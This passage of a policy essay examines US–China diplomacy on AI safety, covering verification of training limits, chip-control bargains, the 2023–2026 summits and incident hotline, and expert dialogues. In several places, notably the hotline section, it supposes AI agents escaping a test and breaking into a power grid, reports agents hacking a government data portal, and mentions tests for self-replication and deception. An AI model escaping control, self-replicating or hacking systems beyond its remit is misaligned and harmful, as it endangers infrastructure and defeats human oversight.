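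A limit on training is much harder to check, because data centres look the same from outside whatever they are doing. Inspectors would have to know how many chips China had, where they were and how much work they had done. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number of smuggled chips is more than five times its lowest, so they couldn't be sure of the total. Export controls probably make this worse, because a company that declared its smuggled chips would be admitting how it got them.

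Bucknall and colleagues describe ways to check compliance without revealing too much. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft first. Similarly, AI inspections could confirm only how much computing power a company used. Publishing the inspection software and paying people to find flaws in it would make hidden backdoors less likely. But methods for measuring chip use are still at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering.

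A lead gives the United States more time to respond to cheating. Suppose both countries agree to stop training, but China secretly continues at the old American speed and inspectors take three months to notice. The United States would end up two months behind if it had started with a one-month lead, but would still be four months ahead if it had started with a seven-month lead. A larger lead therefore makes an agreement safer for the United States but riskier for China, which would fall even further behind if the Americans cheated.

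### Trading chip controls for a deal

After visiting China, Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the chip controls had failed (The Wire China, *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously*, 2026). In the Council's podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he debated the alternative to them with Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House.

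Mallaby thinks a lead of three to six months hardly matters, because companies and armies can easily lose more time than that in putting AI to use. He believes Washington had to choose between depriving China of chips and recruiting it to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. His model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons could have civilian nuclear technology if they didn't build bombs. The United States and China would likewise supply AI to other countries if those countries didn't release dangerous open-weight models. Mallaby argues that the two could enforce this together because almost everyone else needs American chips and only China has any hope of developing an alternative. An American ban on open-weight models would achieve little while Chinese companies kept publishing theirs.

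McGuire replies that managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than having a large American lead. He wants a lead of 18 to 24 months, which China could no longer make up for by adopting AI faster. He agrees that open-weight models are dangerous, but since the best ones are Chinese, he would start by limiting China's capabilities. He doesn't oppose talks, and thinks the two countries could agree on shared dangers such as biological weapons while competing fiercely.

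By the Institute for Progress's figures, the United States would lose roughly three months of its lead under Mallaby's bargain if looser controls let China double its computing power. That might be a fair trade for keeping the most dangerous Chinese model weights off the internet, but a bad one for a promise to hold more meetings. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also doubts that controls alone can stop China from developing advanced AI.

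What the United States offers in return also matters. It can't take back chips it has delivered, but it can end access to rented ones. Mallaby objected that cloud companies might not know which customers were Chinese, but the rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to check. Washington could therefore license some computing power only as long as Beijing kept an agreement.

Sheehan opposes bargaining of this kind because he thinks AI safety requires sustained effort, which a government making a reluctant concession wouldn't put in. His argument is convincing for research and testing, where effort is hard to measure, but less so for publishing weights, because outsiders can see whether a company has published them.

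### Why would China agree while it is behind?

Chinese officials have reason to see export controls and cooperation as contradictory. Washington asks China to accept limits for everyone's safety while openly trying to keep China behind, so an American safety proposal can look like another export control. McGuire says Beijing believes the United States used arms control to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. He also notes that China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, more than twenty years after it opened for signature and long after China had built nuclear weapons.

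However, controls haven't ruled out every agreement. In November 2024, two years after the main chip controls began, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require China to accept a weaker position. Mallaby also heard more debate about controlling AI among Chinese academics and executives than he had expected. By 2024, both Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control (Singer, 2024, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*).

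Whether Beijing would agree to limit AI development would probably depend on the type of limit. If both countries froze their computing power today, the United States would keep roughly nine times as much as China, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse. If they instead agreed on the same maximum size for a training run, American companies would reach it first, and Chinese companies could then catch up. Beijing might welcome that, but Washington would be giving up its lead. The larger the lead, the more each side would lose by accepting the other's preferred deal.

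A country that is losing a race also has more reason to want it to stop. If Chinese leaders thought the United States would soon dominate them, even an unequal limit might look better than no limit. But they would have to trust American companies to obey the limit, and they could instead spend more on chips or sabotage. Bessent's argument is therefore more plausible for talks, in which China gives up little, than for limits that would keep it in second place.

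China has its own reasons to want exchanges on incidents, tests and terrorism. Beijing would have to deal with an escaped AI system in a Chinese power grid even if American models were years ahead.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU have no lead in frontier models to protect. Accidents with American or Chinese models could harm them, and their safety research could help developers in either country. An American lead protects Europeans only if the US shares its benefits, and it didn't when it banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5.

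Many European companies can download Chinese models, so Europe has a direct interest in making those models safer, no matter how far ahead American companies are.

Singer argued in 2024 that Britain should engage China on dangers that both countries want to avoid, while leaving other disputes aside. Britain had set up the world's first AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and persuaded both Washington and Beijing to attend its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Singer suggested agreements on emergency response, a system for stopping work on models that reach certain risk levels, and funding for independent research on verification. He thought these measures were unlikely to improve China's offensive capabilities or reveal Western ones.

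Britain has American companies' secrets to protect, because UK AISI has tested some of their models that the public can't use, such as Mythos Preview. If details of those tests reached China, the companies might stop giving the institute early access, and Britain would lose much of the expertise that makes it worth talking to. Britain could explain how it runs a testing institute, or share results it has already published, without revealing those details. Singer thinks the British government has enough technical knowledge to judge which exchanges would be too risky.

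The EU has an industrial lead to protect in ASML's chip-making machines, whose export the Dutch government controls. European governments would therefore be part of any bargain that loosened controls on chip-making, and they could ask for safety commitments in return. They might disagree with Washington about how much to concede for them, because a slightly smaller American lead would hurt Europe less than it would hurt the United States, while safer Chinese models would benefit both.

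## What has engagement with China achieved?

Official engagement has produced some shared principles, a new government dialogue and a promise of a hotline for AI accidents, most of it in the past seven months. None of it is legally binding, and there is little public evidence that it has changed how anyone builds or tests AI.

| Date | Meeting | What the two governments agreed | What they left open |
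|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park | The most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm | Which precautions to take |
| May 2024 | Talks between officials in Geneva | Nothing in public | A date for the next round |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI that warns of attacks or advises leaders |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Their governments should hold talks on AI | Subjects, participants and dates |
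| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | AI should stay under human control | Whether this covers military decisions, as only the American side claims |

### From Bletchley to Lima

At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. The declaration didn't commit them to any particular precaution, but it gave later negotiators a description of the danger that both the United States and China had accepted.

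The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva six months later. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's technology and industry ministries played only a supporting role. Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier talks on climate change, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. The meeting ended without a joint statement.

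In August 2024 a Chinese press release indicated that there would be a second round of intergovernmental talks (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, 2024), but it never took place. The channel ended when the US presidency changed hands, mainly because of how the Americans had staffed it, according to Asia Society. Xiao calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

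The Lima statement came out of a meeting between the presidents. Ahead of the new talks in 2026, Asia Society still described it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since a leader has few reasons to let a machine decide when to start a nuclear war. It also covers only the final decision to launch. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, that would still comply with the statement, because a human would have made the decision.

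### Four months to arrange a conversation

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement, carried in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no agenda. Bessent thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks.

They took about four months. In July the two sides still had to settle who would attend, where they would meet and what they would discuss, according to Quartz (2026). China expected to spend a month deciding which ministries to send. It now wanted technical rather than political talks, so it may have learned from Geneva, where American experts had met diplomats.

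Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, as Domino Theory reports. The main talks took place in New York just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The two sides discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early about threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The talks were part of consultations on economic and trade issues rather than separate AI talks, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

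### The two versions of the September agreement

After the Washington summit each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet and the version from China's State Council, which are nearly the same:

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
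| Dialogue | The two countries have established it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed, but not yet set up | Agreed, but not yet set up |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept the old name in its own text. The dispute is trivial, but it is a reason to check American accounts of these summits against Chinese ones.

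Neither text defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Officials would still have to decide which incidents qualify. Nobody knows what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, a hack that used AI or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line.

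These details matter because the channel has to work quickly. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power grid, the company would first have to notice and tell Washington. An American official would then have to decide that this was an incident, reach someone in Beijing with authority over the grid, and admit that an American system was responsible. Beijing would have to believe that the attack was an accident. An agreed definition of an incident would help the American official decide faster, and regular contact between the same officials would help Beijing believe the explanation. The scenario is plausible because OpenAI's agents have already hacked websites, including an Australian government data portal.

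A working hotline could therefore keep an accident from turning into a conflict, but it wouldn't prevent the accident. The White House doesn't seem to want the dialogue to go much further. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the same summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

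### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that AI makes. He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The Chinese account is much vaguer. In Xinhua's version, which Global Times carried, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the military agreement in any written statement from the talks.

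Bessent may well have described the conversation correctly, since his account is compatible with what Xi has said publicly. But Beijing has not publicly committed to what Bessent described, so it could later deny agreeing to it.

Bessent also gave a broad and a narrow version of the agreement in one interview. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which might require someone to approve every strike. He also said no "major military operation" should begin without a person, which would allow a commander to order an attack and leave a swarm of drones to choose its own targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

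Even strict wording might change little in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than their opponents. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations. A person who approves a hundred targets in a minute is technically involved but has little time to judge each one. The United States is moving in the same direction. On 30 September it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

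Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable, and reports nothing on AI.

Earlier in November, Bessent had expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would probably do more for safety than anything announced in Shenzhen, because it could help developers find dangerous abilities before the public can use the models. Press reports of his CNBC remarks and Xinhua's account didn't mention this exchange or the opening of the incident channel. The leaders' next chance to report progress is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according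 to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### Talks between experts

Experts kept meeting in Track II dialogues during the two years when officials did not meet. The experts do not represent their governments in these dialogues, so they can explore ideas that an official could not safely raise.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has taken part in 13 rounds of one such dialogue. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* reports that in the latest round, Chinese and American experts discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control". The incident channel lacks agreed terms of this kind. The experts also worked through two scenarios, one about threats from non-state groups and one about AI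 systems that behave inconsistently. When they discussed AI and nuclear weapons, they followed the politicians by starting from the Lima statement.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Governments have not adopted these as rules.

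It is hard to find an exchange among these that clearly changed what a developer did. The best candidate may be Z.ai, which in May 2024 signed the safety commitments from an international summit in Seoul, the successor to Bletchley. Two years later it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to do extra safety work. The delay is in the spirit of the commitments, but Z.ai also had commercial reasons to look responsible, and the model's safeguards turned out to be weak.

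Sheehan writes that Chinese policy experts readily learn from American ideas and adapt them. If so, Western safety research can affect Chinese rules without any formal meeting, and it would be difficult to trace a rule to a particular conversation.

### Is China a serious partner?

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but much of that regulation has little to do with catastrophic risks. Sheehan explains that the early rules were meant to control what AI wrote and spread online, to protect the existing system of censorship. Regulators have since used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content and to restrict companion chatbots, and they are starting to add safeguards for AI agents. As a result, Beijing has officials who know how to make companies test their models, but a model that passes a test for forbidden political content can still help someone hack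 a network.

Chinese guidance on the most extreme dangers is newer and mostly voluntary. In September 2025, a national standards committee published a framework that lists loss of human control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the risks of AI. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had published a framework for frontier risks that July. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models that are now well out of date. It checked them for several dangers, including self-replication and deception, and reported that none had crossed its red lines.

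Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments through an industry association in December 2024. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave Z.ai and DeepSeek a D for safety and Alibaba a D minus. These grades put the Chinese developers near the bottom of the list, but Meta and xAI also got a D, and the highest-graded American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, got only a C plus.

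Many Chinese experts want limited cooperation. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes one from Tsinghua who calls a sweeping framework unrealistic. She prefers narrow subjects such as safety tests, scenario exercises and communication about incidents. American experts like Sheehan propose something similar, which is a good sign for talks with modest aims.

Nothing Beijing has agreed to would slow Chinese AI down. When the foreign ministry announced the dialogue in May, it said the two countries needed to work together to promote AI development as well as improve governance. China's AI Plus policy sets targets for faster adoption. Beijing might still accept a slowdown if a disaster frightened its leaders, but nothing in the record so far supports an American plan that needs Chinese companies to slow down voluntarily.

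### Is the United States a reliable partner?

Beijing has its own reasons to be cautious. The American side of the Geneva channel disappeared with the Biden administration, and a future president could drop the new one just as easily. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but Trump has shown no interest in one.

His statements about regulation are also difficult to interpret. After Shenzhen he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety. At the summit he had said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology. The two positions are compatible if he wants each country to regulate itself, with some coordination. But a Chinese negotiator couldn't tell from them which American rules to expect. Two Senate bills on human responsibility and skills in the use of military AI have not passed, so Congress has not backed up the principle Bessent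 announced.

Chinese ministries objected to the November chip rule, which came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Washington considers chip controls and safety talks separate matters. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* shows how hard they are to keep apart, because Bessent set up the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and his department helped write the chip rule. Beijing stayed in the talks despite the rule, which may mean that it values them for their own sake or that it doesn't want to risk the wider trade truce by leaving.

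### Do talks depend on the American lead?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve discussions on AI. After Shenzhen, Trump said that America was leading "by a lot". Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators instead say Washington asked for the talks because it fears losing its lead.

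The dates fit Chan's explanation a little better. Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May, two months before Kimi K3 set off headlines that America had lost its lead, so the headlines can't have caused the decision. They didn't stop the preparations either. Reuters reported the plans for the dialogue on 21 July, five days after Moonshot announced the model. Either the administration never believed the headlines, or it was willing to talk without feeling far ahead.

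The measured gap explains even less about when the two governments talk. It was about seven months when Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May, but it also averaged about seven months from 2023 to 2025, a period that included most of the two years without official talks. The gap has therefore been roughly the same in a long period without talks as in six months with three summits.

Leaders' beliefs about the gap may matter more than its size, as Chan suggests, and the two governments' beliefs can differ. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, while Chinese commentators think their country is gaining the upper hand. As long as each government thinks time is on its side, both can tell their supporters they are negotiating from strength.

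Politics is a simpler explanation. The Geneva channel ended when the US presidency changed hands, and the new talks grew out of a trade truce that both leaders wanted. The same officials handle trade and AI, which has helped the AI dialogue so far but means a trade dispute could end it. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

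The same two presidents held all three summits of 2026, so the summits are closer to one case than to three. They do show that the two countries can discuss AI safety while the United States tightens its chip controls, which some people on both sides had doubted. But Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.
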